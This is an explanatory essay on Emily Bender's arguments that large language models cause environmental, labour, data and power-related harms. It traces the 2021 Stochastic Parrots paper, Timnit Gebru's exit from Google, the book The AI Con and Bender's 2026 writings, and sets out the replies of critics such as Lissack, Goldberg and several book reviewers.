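# Emily Bender's case against large language models on cost, labour, data and power, and the replies to it

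## Who Emily Bender is, and the works in which the argument is made

Emily M. Bender is an American linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Since 2021 she and her co-authors have argued that LLMs cause environmental, labour and social harm to people who gain little from them, that their makers rely on badly documented text taken without consent, and that the technology concentrates power in a few companies. These arguments form the harms case. Bender also makes a separate capability claim, that language models do not understand language and are of little real use. Some of her critics reject this claim but accept many of the harms.

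Bender received her doctorate from Stanford in 2000, with a thesis on the grammar of African American Vernacular English, and has taught at the University of Washington since 2003. Her field, computational linguistics, studies human language using computers. Its engineering side, natural language processing (NLP), produces tools for translation, speech recognition and search. Much of her technical work concerns grammars that linguists write as explicit rules. She built the LinGO Grammar Matrix, an open-source starter kit for writing such grammars for many languages. Colleagues also know her for the "Bender Rule", her advice that researchers should always name the language they are working on. In 2024 she was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main learned society of the field whose direction she criticises. The capability claim goes back to a 2020 paper in which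 she and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

Bender had three co-authors on the 2021 paper that began the dispute. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, both computer scientists, led Google's ethical AI team together at the time. Gebru had also co-written a study showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour, and had co-founded the group Black in AI. Angelina McMillan-Major was a doctoral student in linguistics at Bender's university. The sociologist Alex Hanna, who worked under Gebru at Google, co-wrote Bender's 2025 book.

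### Language models, and what "larger" meant

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings. Given some text, the model estimates how likely each possible token (a character, a word or part of a word) is to come next or to fill a gap. After "the cat sat on the", a decent model of English gives "mat" a high probability and "of" a very low one. To write text, a program repeatedly picks a likely next token, adds it to the end and runs the prediction again on the longer string.

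The idea of a language model goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1949. From the early 1980s, engineers used language models as parts of larger systems. A speech recogniser, for instance, might produce several candidate transcriptions, and the language model would help pick the one that looked most like English. Those models usually used no more than the five preceding words. The Transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, can use far longer stretches of text, and models built on it can stay on topic for paragraphs.

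A model of this kind consists largely of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. Training sets these numbers. A program feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction with the token that occurs, adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable, and repeats this across the whole dataset. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. The parameters no longer change, but every answer still takes computation. Developers pay for a training run once, and for inference as long as people use the model. Bender and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that inference in commercial use might cost far more than training in the long run.

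In the debate of 2020 and 2021, "larger" referred to both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. The paper's list of models shows how fast both were growing.

| Year | Model | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT (Google) | 340 million | 16 GB |
| 2019 | MegatronLM (Nvidia) | 8.3 billion | 174 GB |
| 2020 | T-NLG (Microsoft) | 17 billion | 174 GB |
| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 570 GB |
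| 2021 | Switch-C (Google) | 1.6 trillion | 745 GB |

Between the first row and the last, the parameter count rises about 4,600-fold and the amount of training text about 47-fold. Developers built larger models because Transformers kept improving on the field's standard tests as they grew, whereas earlier neural designs had gained little from extra parameters. Some researchers were already making models smaller. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had only 66 million parameters. But larger models got the best scores, and the paper's subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?"

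Models with more parameters generally need more computing, and so more electricity and money. Adding more training text makes it harder to know what a dataset contains. Bender objects partly to the size of these costs and partly to who bears them. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls, without compensation, on people who are not party to the activity, such as the harm exhaust fumes do to people living beside a busy road. Bender made the same point in *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021), an article from her university's news service, UW News, when she urged people to ask "who's getting the benefit and who's paying the cost".

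### The paper and the departures from Google

Seven people wrote the paper in the autumn of 2020, five of them at Google. Bender (2022) names all seven in her lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. The three not yet introduced are Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. The group submitted the paper to the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, a computer science meeting. Fortune (2020) reported that Google then asked Gebru either to withdraw it or to remove the Google employees' names.

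Gebru would not do so without an explanation. She wanted to know who had given the internal feedback on the paper, but Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, was unwilling to tell her, according to Data Center Dynamics. She told Megan Kacholia, a vice president, that if the company could not meet her conditions, she would agree on a last date and leave after a transition. She also sent a bitter email to an internal list for women in Google's Brain research group and their allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* quotes her telling them to stop writing documents "because it doesn't make a difference". She announced on Twitter on the evening of 2 December that the company had forced her out, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

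Dean gave Google's version in an email to research staff. He wrote that the authors had submitted the paper to the conference before the company finished reviewing it, and that Gebru had offered to leave if Google did not meet her demands. "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google," VentureBeat quotes him as writing. Fortune (2020) reported the day after Gebru's announcement that, according to Dean, internal reviewers had found that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and "ignored too much relevant research", including work on more efficient models.

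Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her over the email to colleagues. She posted parts of a message, quoted by NDTV, in which Kacholia said Google could not meet the demands, respected Gebru's decision to leave, and found the email to the list "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". By then Google had cut off Gebru's work account. Hanna, still at Google, mocked a message announcing that "your boss has resigned when your boss hasn't resigned". An open letter supporting Gebru had 415 signatures from Google staff and 521 from outside when Data Center Dynamics reported on it.

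The two accounts differ less than the words "fired" and "resigned" suggest. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google refused them. But she had proposed to agree on a leaving date, and Google instead ended her employment at once and complained about her conduct when it did so. Calling that a resignation means treating a conditional offer, with the date still open, as a final decision.

By the time Bender and her co-authors presented the paper on 10 March 2021, Mitchell had left Google too. Both women said that the company had fired them, for reasons that UW News described as unsettled. The published version carries four names, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". A closing note says that of the seven authors "some were required by their employer to remove their names", and Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson appear instead among the people thanked for comments.

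Dean's complaint about missing research bears on whether the paper is right, while Google's treatment of its staff does not. The paper reports no new measurements. Bender described the work to UW News as "surveying literature across a broad range of fields", and a survey can mislead by leaving research out. The dispute also gave the paper an audience that few academic conference papers reach. Bender kept a complete list of her press appearances until November 2020. Her *Media* page now lists only a selection, which still runs to hundreds of items.

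### From researchers to the public

Bender and her colleagues wrote for fellow researchers, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Few people outside the field had then typed a question into a language model. The consumer products that the paper mentions are voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and journalists covering the Google affair had to explain language models as something that improved search engines. The paper asks NLP researchers to weigh environmental and financial costs before starting a project, to collect only as much data as they can document, and to spend more effort on methods that do not depend on size. It also considers what people might lose if the field turned away from ever larger models, such as better automatic captions for deaf people.

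The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from this paper. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and the phrase describes a language model as combining forms of words by probability, "without any reference to meaning". After ChatGPT's release, the phrase spread well beyond the paper. In December 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that he was a stochastic parrot and so was the reader. Bender increasingly addressed general audiences, in newspapers and magazines and, with Hanna, on the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*. In March 2023 the paper's four listed authors issued a joint statement on the open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

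Bender and Hanna's book, *The AI Con*, came out in the United States on 13 May 2025 and in Britain nine days later. They wrote it to persuade the public, whereas the paper was a call for researchers to plan more carefully. They give readers questions to put to anyone selling an AI product and encourage them to refuse products that fail the test. A central theme of the book is data work, the human labour of labelling, rating, writing and filtering the material from which developers build models, which has no section in the paper. Another is the effect of automation on other people's jobs.

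Bender's most systematic recent statement of the argument is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article in the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Science, Technology, and Society*. She declines to define "artificial intelligence" because, she argues, it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Instead, she examines how people use the term: as the name of a research field and of an approach to the study of the mind, as a parlour trick, as an ideology, and as a way to hide labour, shift accountability and centralise power. The preprint is dated 14 January 2026, and the article was published on 25 June. Its tone is more measured than the book's and its references are much fuller, so it is the better guide to what Bender now takes the evidence to be.

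Bender returned to the original paper in two further texts in 2026: an essay, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, published in May, and an interview with Gwendolyn Rak, "Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on 'Stochastic Parrots'", published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* on 30 June. Mitchell also wrote her own update that year. Five years after the paper appeared, readers no longer agreed on what "stochastic parrots" had meant. Salvaggio (2026), an artist who writes about AI and respects the paper, reported being increasingly disoriented about what it claimed, as opposed to what people said it claimed, and went through the key passage sentence by sentence to find out.

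Both lead authors were still arguing in the autumn of 2026 that AI does harm. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) interviewed Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, about the environmental toll of data centres, which she considers largely unnecessary. Two weeks later, as Anthropic's shares began trading, Bender told the Seattle television station KIRO 7 that she wanted regulators to attend to "the real harms": damage to the environment, workers, education and health care (*UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage*, 2026).

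## The case in Bender's own terms

The 2021 paper's argument has six premises and a modest conclusion. Bender and colleagues did not number the premises, but listing them makes it easier to see what evidence would count for or against each.

1. Larger language models cost more energy and money to build and run than smaller ones.
2. The environmental cost falls most heavily on people who benefit least from the models.
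3. High costs shut out researchers without large budgets, and the need for enormous amounts of text leaves out most of the world's languages.
4. A dataset that developers gather from across the web becomes too large to document, and without documentation the people it harms have no recourse.
5. Researchers who spend their effort on making models larger have less of it for methods that might be more useful.
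6. Readers take fluent text for the words of someone who means them and will answer for them, but no one stands behind the text that a language model produces.

They concluded that researchers should weigh the costs of size before pursuing it, and put more work into alternatives.

### Who pays for size

The link between size and cost is the easiest of these to check. Bender and colleagues relied on estimates by Strubell and colleagues, who found that raising an English-to-German translation system's score by 0.1 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, cost about $150,000 in computing. That figure comes from neural architecture search, in which a program trains and compares many candidate designs, so it reflects the expense of that method more than of size. The growth in computing for the largest training runs, 300,000-fold in six years, is better evidence. Researchers also had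 little reason to economise. Schwartz and colleagues sampled papers from three leading conferences held in 2018 and 2019 and found that better accuracy was presented as the main contribution in most of them, and better efficiency in none.

The paper's moral argument rests mainly on its claim about who bears the environmental harm. Climate change harms the world's most marginalised communities first, while language products at the time mostly served people who could afford a smart speaker and spoke a language variety it could handle. Bender and her co-authors asked whether people in the Maldives, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, should bear the environmental damage from ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. The argument requires that such communities both suffer the damage and miss the benefit. The places most harmed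 by climate change shift slowly, but the account of who benefits describes the products of 2021 and needs rechecking as more people use language models and developers add more languages.

On exclusion, the paper cites an estimate that over 90 per cent of the world's languages, with more than a billion users, had little or no support from language technology. The barriers include money and a lack of text, since most languages do not have terabytes of writing online. As an alternative, Bender and her co-authors pointed to Masakhane, a project on machine translation for African languages that involves communities in the research and works without huge datasets. The evidence they reported on large models is mixed. A multilingual version of BERT, trained on 104 languages, had beaten single-language models on several tasks for four languages with little data. Another survey found that single-language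 models generally did better when their developers had tailored the design or added more text. Large models can therefore help speakers of small languages, even where another approach would work better.

### Data, research effort and trust

Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for the position of developers whose dataset was never documented and is now too large to document. Without a record of what went in, researchers cannot trace a known harm to its source or look for harms that nobody has noticed. Testing the finished model does not replace that record, because testers have to know in advance which groups to test for, and they usually start from American categories such as race and gender. Some automated tools for detecting abusive text are themselves biased, and rate sentences as more toxic because they mention a marginalised group.

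Documentation is only a step towards accountability, and the co-authors wrote only that it allows for "potential accountability". A regulator could fine a company for a harmful product without a full list of its training texts, and a perfectly documented dataset does not by itself give an injured person anyone to complain to. The premise is most convincing as a claim about investigation, because nobody can examine a cause that was not recorded.

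Bender and her co-authors argued that work on large language models took researchers' time away from other work. About 26 per cent of the papers they sampled from three main NLP conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and many researchers were busy measuring how well BERT and similar models did on tests of language understanding. Other researchers had shown that models sometimes passed such tests by exploiting accidental cues in the questions. When they removed the cues, the models no longer appeared to understand. Bender and her co-authors therefore asked whether the field had learned anything about building machines that understand, or had been "led down the garden path". This part of the argument relies on the capability claim. They also regretted that researchers were not spending the time on small, carefully chosen datasets in more languages, a complaint that does not depend on what a large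 model understands.

The argument about fluent text begins with how people interpret one another. Besides decoding the words, a listener works out what the speaker believes, what he is trying to get across and what they both know. Readers form a similar, partial picture of authors they have never met. They do the same with text from a language model, and imagine someone who means what it says. Bender and colleagues argue that the coherence readers find in such text comes largely from the readers' own skill at interpretation.

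They describe several ways this could hurt people. Readers may absorb stereotypes that the model picked up from its training text, and developers may then train the next model on the generated text. Extremists could fill a message board with generated posts, so that a possible recruit feels surrounded by like-minded people. A fluent mistranslation can hide its own errors. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. That case shows the danger of trusting fluent output, but it is only indirect evidence about generated text, because the post was a short phrase by a real author who meant something by it. The co-authors also warn that users could extract personal details a model had memorised, a risk unrelated to fluency.

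In their view, most of these risks involve synthetic text entering a conversation without any person or organisation being accountable for it. In a footnote, they suggest distinguishing controlled text generation from real communicative intent by asking whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This leaves room for a legal remedy, since a law could make companies accountable for what their chatbots tell people without any change to the model.

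### What the 2021 paper asked for

The recommendations follow the premises closely. Researchers should weigh a project's cost in advance, report the energy and computing they use, and judge models on efficiency as well as accuracy. They should also budget for documentation at the start, keep the dataset small enough to document within that budget, and record why they chose the material and who might suffer if the model fails.

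Two of the proposals come from outside NLP. One is the pre-mortem, which businesses use before launching a product. The team imagines that the project has failed and works backwards to the causes. A group planning a medical chatbot, for example, would suppose that a patient had been harmed and ask which of its decisions had led to the harm. Bender and colleagues liked the method because it makes a team consider alternatives to its plan and directs attention to the worst case, whereas the field usually reported averages and selected successes.

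Value sensitive design is a set of methods for finding out whom a technology will affect and what matters to them. It covers direct stakeholders, who use the system, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected when others use it. A designer might convene a panel of people with experience of the problem, or write scenarios about how the system could change their lives. These methods work best early, before researchers become attached to an idea.

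None of these proposals is a ban. The conclusion calls on researchers to "carefully weigh these risks while pursuing this research direction", which assumes that at least some of them will carry on. The discussion of captions for deaf people shows how they might weigh the risks. Larger language models had helped improve the speech recognition used for captions, but the co-authors argued that researchers should first look for other ways to improve it. If large models proved essential, they said, researchers should treat them as a dual-use technology, with both good and harmful applications, and keep them for speech recognition while limiting the harm from generated text. The co-authors suggested regulation, and watermarks that would make such text detectable.

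Bender and her co-authors were stricter about systems that imitate people. They wrote that work on "synthetic human behavior" is "a bright line in ethical AI development", and that researchers must understand and model its effects on society to prevent foreseeable harm. This allows the work to go ahead, but on a condition that is demanding for any company with a chatbot to release.

The paper does not answer the question in its title. It sets no size beyond which a model is too big, and offers no method for weighing a deaf viewer's gain against a flood victim's loss. Two research groups could therefore follow every recommendation and reach opposite decisions.

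### Hype as the new target

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna criticise more than the size of language models. They write that "AI" "is a marketing term", which companies apply to unrelated products when they gain from making them seem human. They prefer to talk about automation, and sort it into five kinds: making decisions, such as who gets bail or a loan; classifying things, such as faces in photographs; recommending films or purchases; converting material from one form to another, as in transcription and translation; and generating text and images. Using one name for all five lets success in one area lend credibility to the others. For example, someone impressed by a chatbot may be more willing to let software decide who receives social benefits.

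Bender traces the practice to the grant proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where John McCarthy and his colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence". They needed one label for a mixed set of research problems that would appeal to a funder and set them apart from the rival field of cybernetics. She adds that the systems now sold under the name are separate and purpose-built, even where they share components. That is true of a chess program and a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but less true of LLMs, which people use for translation, summaries and conversation. The advice to separate the technologies therefore does not settle how to judge one system with many uses.

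In the book, Bender and Hanna define hype as inflating a product or a person so that others feel they must buy or invest early or lose out. They then describe the investment it attracts. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students auctioned a company that had no product and only its name on its website, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. In the second quarter of 2024, venture capitalists put $27.1 billion, nearly half of their investments for the quarter, into AI and machine learning companies. These sums show how much investors would pay for a promise, but not that the promise was false. Hinton's company did have a paper demonstrating a real success in deep learning, the approach behind today's systems.

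Bender and Hanna also argue that hype shifts authority. In *What AI Is Really Doing to Your Job, Your Brain, and the Planet*, a summary of their book, they write that AI systems suit those who want to take money away from social services and justify austerity. They predict that the powerful will go on seeing human professionals while everyone else gets an AI imitation. They point to Greg Corrado, Google's head of health AI, who promoted the company's medical model, Med-PaLM, but said he would not want it to be part of his own family's health care.

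Hanna gave another example when she and Bender spoke to the editor of Tech Policy Press (Hendrix, 2025, *Taking on the AI Con*). She described software that two Los Angeles non-profits had bought to speed up building permits after the city's fires. In her view, it bypassed the urban planners whose job was to examine the plans. The worry in both examples is that people who answer to patients or residents lose some of their say to whoever buys or supplies the software. Whether that happens depends on how much the professionals can still overrule the software.

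The best-known claim in the book is that AI's enthusiasts and those who predict catastrophe tell the same story. The argument begins with a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked participants for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that AI would destroy humanity, and got answers from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna argue that promises of an easy life and warnings of extinction both present the technology as immensely powerful, which flatters the companies that make it and distracts from the people it is already hurting. They contrast the imagined disaster with the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in 2020, after police trusted a false match from facial recognition software, and the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, eight months pregnant, after another false match in 2023. Williams and Woodruff are both Black, as are most of the people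 known to have been misidentified in this way.

This argument explains why companies might welcome talk of doom, but it does not show that the danger is unreal, since a belief can be convenient for a seller and still be true. The facial recognition examples support the book's wider case about automation but show little about language models. The book's own advice to treat the technologies separately applies to their harms as much as to their successes.

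### Questions, refusal and ridicule

The book accepts some products sold as AI, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the closest look, because they have a clear task, suitable training data and proper testing. Bender told Hendrix that a reader could tell the difference by no longer calling the product AI and asking what it automates, what goes in, what comes out, and whether the input contains enough information for the output. A recording of speech contains enough to produce a transcript, but a photograph of a face cannot show whether someone is a criminal, because criminality is a social category and not a physical trait.

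If a product passes this test, Bender asks whose labour went into it, whether the training data resemble the situation in which people will use it, and whether the developers tested it for that purpose. She also asks who benefits, who might suffer, and what those who suffer can do about it. She regards a missing answer as a strong reason to refuse the product. The burden of proof therefore shifts to the seller, and anyone may turn a product down if the seller has not made the case for it. The 2021 paper had left researchers to weigh the risks of their own projects.

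Bender and Hanna suggest both individual and collective responses. People can refuse to use the systems, and they can use what Bender and Hanna call "ridicule as praxis", publicly making fun of how shoddy and tacky the products are. The mockery is meant to make the technology seem less inevitable, though it doesn't change the evidence about costs and benefits. Collectively, people can press for regulation and for labour contracts that keep workers in control of their jobs. The main example is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which lasted 148 days and won contract terms on generative AI. Bender told Hendrix that laws protecting the right to organise are an important kind of AI regulation.

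### The clarifications of 2026

In her May 2026 essay, Bender explained that she was criticising people's actions rather than the models. She also called "stochastic parrot" a description, not an argument. Both points make the harms case easier to assess. A charge of carelessness with other people's data applies to the people who decide to collect it, because a program cannot be careless. If "stochastic parrot" only describes how a language model works, an impressive performance by a model may cast doubt on the description, but it does not answer the premises about energy, exclusion or documentation. Calling a model a parrot does not establish those premises either.

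Bender also emphasizes people in her advice about wording. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing systems by what people build them or use them to do, and avoiding metaphors about thinking. A reporter following this advice would write that an insurer used software to reject a claim, not that an algorithm rejected it. Bender and Inie admit that some of the alternatives are longer and a little clunky.

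Bender's encyclopedia article adds a causal step that the 2021 paper lacked. She distinguishes the ordinary aim of making a system work on new examples from the ambition to build a machine that learns as flexibly as a person. Anyone who pursues that ambition with systems that learn from data, she argues, has to assume that data can represent everything about human experience. She holds that this assumption encourages the exploitation of data workers and makes baseless projects seem respectable, such as detecting a person's politics or sexuality from a photograph. On this account, the ambition produces some of the harm, so more careful documentation would not fully prevent it.

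Her practical advice was hardening at the same time. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a February lecture, Bender (2026) urged humanities scholars to resist calls to use AI in their teaching and scholarship. An April issue of the newsletter for her podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, was titled "Why you should refuse to let your doctor record you" and followed a physical therapist's question to Bender about using automatic note-taking software. The book's account of doom has not softened either. In the opening of a September issue, relayed automatically by RSS Parrot's *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* feed, Bender and her co-writers describe a subculture in the industry that "fervently believes they are building a machine god".

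### The argument against "ethical" use

Many people who accept the harms still think careful use can be justified, a position that Bender and Muldowney (2026) call an "untenable middle ground" in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*. Decca Muldowney has been a writer-in-residence at Gebru's institute. The piece appeared in the newsletter on 28 August. That day, Bender (2026) announced it on Mastodon as a guide to moving "towards firm 'AI' resistance".

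The six problems are habits that Bender and Muldowney have noticed in discussions, though not in every discussion or every person. Three are reactions to criticism. Some users hear an attack on the technology as an attack on themselves, some accuse critics of hypocrisy because they eat meat or fly, and some complain that a hard line will put others off. Bender and Muldowney reply that they are criticising the systems, the companies behind them and the governments increasingly under those companies' influence, and that charges of hypocrisy would rule out action on any problem. These replies answer bad objections to the critics, but they do not show that responsible use is impossible.

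The other three habits involve reasons for using the systems, and here the replies matter more:

- **People have real needs.** Defenders say that chatbots could bring health advice or education to people who lack them. Bender and Muldowney answer that a real problem does not make a proposed solution effective, or worth what it costs. That is correct, but it leaves open whether a particular tool does help, which someone has to find out case by case.
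- **AI has produced scientific results.** They answer that press coverage often hides which technology the scientists used and how. The reply works against anyone who credits chatbots with the achievements of a different kind of system. It has no force where the scientists did use a language model.
- **Careful users can protect themselves.** They ask how such users could know that they are safe, and add that talking up one's own use sets a risky example. A gradual loss of skill is hard to notice in oneself, so the question is a good one. It is less troubling where the user has an independent check, as a programmer does who can run the code.

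Near the end of the piece, they also argue that defending some uses as "not all bad" makes people complicit in promoting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, all of which they consider clearly bad actors. This objection applies even to a harmless use, because it concerns the credibility that a defender lends the companies. It is hard to say how much credibility one person's use lends them. The objection is weaker for someone who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computer and says nothing in its maker's favour.

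One of Bender and Muldowney's two suggestions is to stop treating AI as a single thing. Optical character recognition, which turns a picture of a page into text that a computer can search, has served reporters for years and improves with better language models. A researcher can value it without defending chatbots. People can also use a chatbot for the same job, but Bender and Muldowney deny that this justifies generative AI in research or journalism.

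The other is to examine one's values. A journalist should ask what these tools allow that older reporting methods do not, what evidence there is that they work, and whether the result is valuable enough to outweigh the ethical problems. Anyone thinking of using a chatbot should ask what need it meets and how else to meet it. The last question for journalists still requires weighing benefits against harms, and a journalist could in principle answer yes, although the rest of the piece leaves little doubt that the authors expect a no.

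### 2021 and 2026 compared

| Point | 2021 paper | Bender's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | NLP researchers | Scholars, journalists and anyone tempted to use a chatbot |
| Target | The race to build larger language models | The companies selling "AI", and governments in thrall to them |
| Who bears the costs | Mostly people who gain little from the models | Those people, and sometimes the users themselves |
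| Real needs, such as captions | A possible reason to keep large models, with safeguards | A reason to look for another way to meet the need |
| Narrow language tools | Speech recognition is worth improving | Character recognition is worth using, but not as "AI" |
| What to do | Weigh costs first, document data, redirect research | Refuse and resist |

Some of the change comes from addressing a different audience. A researcher in 2020 could choose a smaller model or a better-documented dataset. Most people who use a chatbot in 2026 have no say in how a company builds it, and refusing to use it is one of the few choices they have. Bender still distinguishes a narrow tool with a clear purpose from a machine that produces text on any subject. She approved of character recognition in 2026, much as she had approved of speech recognition in 2021.

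Bender's general verdict on text generators has moved from weighing harms against benefits to refusal, and the six premises of 2021 are not enough to support refusal. Someone could accept all six and still use an LLM carefully, reasoning that the benefit is large and one more user adds little harm. Bender needs at least two more premises. The first is that the benefits are too small, or too easy to get in other ways, to outweigh the harm. This depends heavily on how well the systems work. The second is that people who use or defend the products strengthen the companies responsible for the harm. This depends on whether refusal by individuals, or by organised groups such as unions, can change what those companies do.

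## The replies: who disputes what

### The first objections, in January 2021

Two detailed replies to the "Stochastic Parrots" paper appeared in January 2021, before its authors had presented it. In *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots*, Lissack (2021) accused them of passing off advocacy as research, leaving their assumptions unstated, and reciting harms "as if benefits did not matter". Michael Lissack, a philosopher of science at Tongji University in Shanghai, worked from a draft that had circulated in late December. He had already said publicly that Gebru's departure from Google was appropriate.

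He nevertheless agreed with much of the draft. He thought researchers should ask whether bigger models were better, and he shared the doubts it raised about leaderboards, the public rankings of models by test score. He also wrote that it was dangerous to let people take GPT-3's paragraphs for coherent thought, and that the public needed constant warnings about this.

Lissack's best objection is to the draft's table of language models' environmental impact. He could not find how often developers caused that impact or what anyone gained from each run, and without this information a reader cannot judge whether a model was worth building. He also complained, as Dean had, that the draft omitted work on efficiency, although the published version does mention compressed models such as DistilBERT.

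Lissack is less convincing about hidden assumptions. He attributes twelve to the co-authors, among them that an action is fair only if it also helps the worst-off, that nothing can ever offset environmental damage, and that some people are wise enough to choose what a model should learn from. The first is close to the paper's argument about the Maldives and Sudan. The second does not fit the published version, which treats captions for deaf people as a possible reason to keep large models. On the third, Lissack had built a search tool on hand-picked sources and thought the method good for tools with known uses. For other tools, he argued, it would miss whatever the curators had not expected and give them the power to censor. He also compared the paper's one-sidedness to the conduct of Diederik Stapel, a psychologist who invented his data. The comparison is unfair, because readers can look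 up the works a survey cites.

In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on NLP, endorsed most of the original paper and recommended reading it, but objected to its focus on model size. He argued that a small model trained on bad text can be as biased as a large one and is just as much a stochastic parrot. He also argued that the number of parameters doesn't determine how much energy a model uses. Switch-C, the largest model in the paper's list, was more efficient than some smaller ones, while a model that reuses the same parameters in several layers has a low parameter count but still needs a lot of computing. Goldberg feared that people would conclude that small models were safe.

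Gebru replied on social media that "size" included the amount of training data, and the definition in Bender and colleagues' introduction does include it. Goldberg answered that they had still shown only that a large dataset does not guarantee quality, not that it does any harm. He overlooks their point about documentation debt, which grows with the dataset. His argument is stronger on energy and bias, where a small parameter count guarantees very little. A reader of his piece added that size also makes research expensive, because researchers need several costly processors just to run a large model and study it.

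Goldberg also thought the co-authors took a political side without saying so. He read the paper's section on harms as a demand that models describe the world as the co-authors wished it to be. He argued that many people have good reason to want a model that reproduces its sources, including slurs. A filter built on a model trained without slurs will not recognise them, and historians may want to study the prejudices in old texts. One critic replied in the comments that text from the web is itself a skewed sample, noting that GPT-3 associated Muslims with terrorism although the great majority of the world's two billion Muslims are not violent. Goldberg answered that he had never assumed the web represents the world, only that a model of Reddit, for example, should be able to reflect how people write on Reddit. He conceded that the models of the time probably failed to do even that accurately.

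He later conceded that the section might be a list of risks for a careful user to consider, in which case he had little objection to it. That reading fits the paper's recommendations better. A historian who documents a prejudiced collection and explains what the model is for has done what Bender and her co-authors asked. Another commenter raised a harder problem for their remedy, which is that a small dataset can leave out small groups altogether. Fairness researchers often use a German credit dataset with only 1,000 entries, which is very unlikely to capture the difficulties of the country's 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority.

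### The book's reviewers

Some reviewers praised *The AI Con*. Its website quotes *Library Journal* calling it "thorough, witty, and accessible". The more critical reviewers mostly complained that Bender and Hanna would not admit that the technology has benefits.

Jerry Lawson, a lawyer who writes about legal technology, made that complaint in LLRX's *Book Review* in July 2025. He still agreed that data centres use dangerous amounts of energy, that AI could reduce the in-person mentoring through which people become experts, and that governments might use it as an excuse to underfund social services. He preferred *AI Snake Oil*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also attack hype but acknowledge from the start that generative AI is already useful.

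Lawson's most telling example is an interview with the podcast host Alex Kantrowitz, who said that ChatGPT had helped him get more out of a short holiday in Paris. By Lawson's account, Bender and Hanna told him to forget about efficiency, look at French newspapers and ask people in the city for tips, though Kantrowitz does not speak French. Lawson thinks they judged the tool by how it works and ignored what it had done for the user. Bender and Hanna could still argue that such a gain is small compared with the harms they describe, but they would have to grant the gain and make that comparison.

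Lawson's example from education is weaker. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, had suggested that AI could make schooling much more equal. Bender and Hanna, who quote him without naming him, predict that privileged students will get the tools and attentive teachers, while most students get overworked lecturers and software. Lawson taught for two years in one of the poorest counties in West Virginia, and says AI would have made him a better teacher there. He may well be right, but Bender and Hanna were predicting what administrators would do. Schools could still buy chatbots instead of hiring teachers, even if some teachers use them well.

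*"The AI Con" Con*, published on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, is much more hostile. The reviewer concedes that the book is very well written and lists "some real harms", but thinks almost all its arguments are bad. The reviewer's main complaint is about the book's method: "Sober analysis requires comparisons, not just a catalogue of grievances." For instance, Bender and Hanna report that chatbots sometimes give bad advice to people seeking therapy, but leave out the good advice they could give. The reviewer applies the same standard to the book's figures for energy and water, and sees a contradiction in the idea that useless systems are replacing writers.

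The reviewer also points out that some of the book's arguments would count equally against things we accept. Bender and Hanna worry that AI's prestige will narrow science to the questions it can handle, but any successful new method carries that risk. They also object that "general intelligence" has no accepted definition. The reviewer answers that philosophers have no accepted definition of knowledge either, yet knowledge exists. These good points damage the book's arguments about usefulness and the future of AI, but do much less damage to its arguments about harms. The reviewer doesn't discuss text taken without consent or the power of a few companies, and discusses the people behind AI systems mainly through the example of self-driving cars with human overseers.

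Marc Schroeder has the opposite complaint, that the book does not go far enough. He teaches computer science at Mount Royal University in Canada and is vice-president of the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), for which he reviewed the book. He accepts its account of the technology and of the damage to education, health care and journalism. Bender and Hanna close with a list of measures that governments ought to adopt, but he points out that the Canadian and American governments are both promoting AI. He thinks they "put too much faith in calling out hype" and mention unions only briefly, when he sees a larger and stronger labour movement as the only real hope of making governments act.

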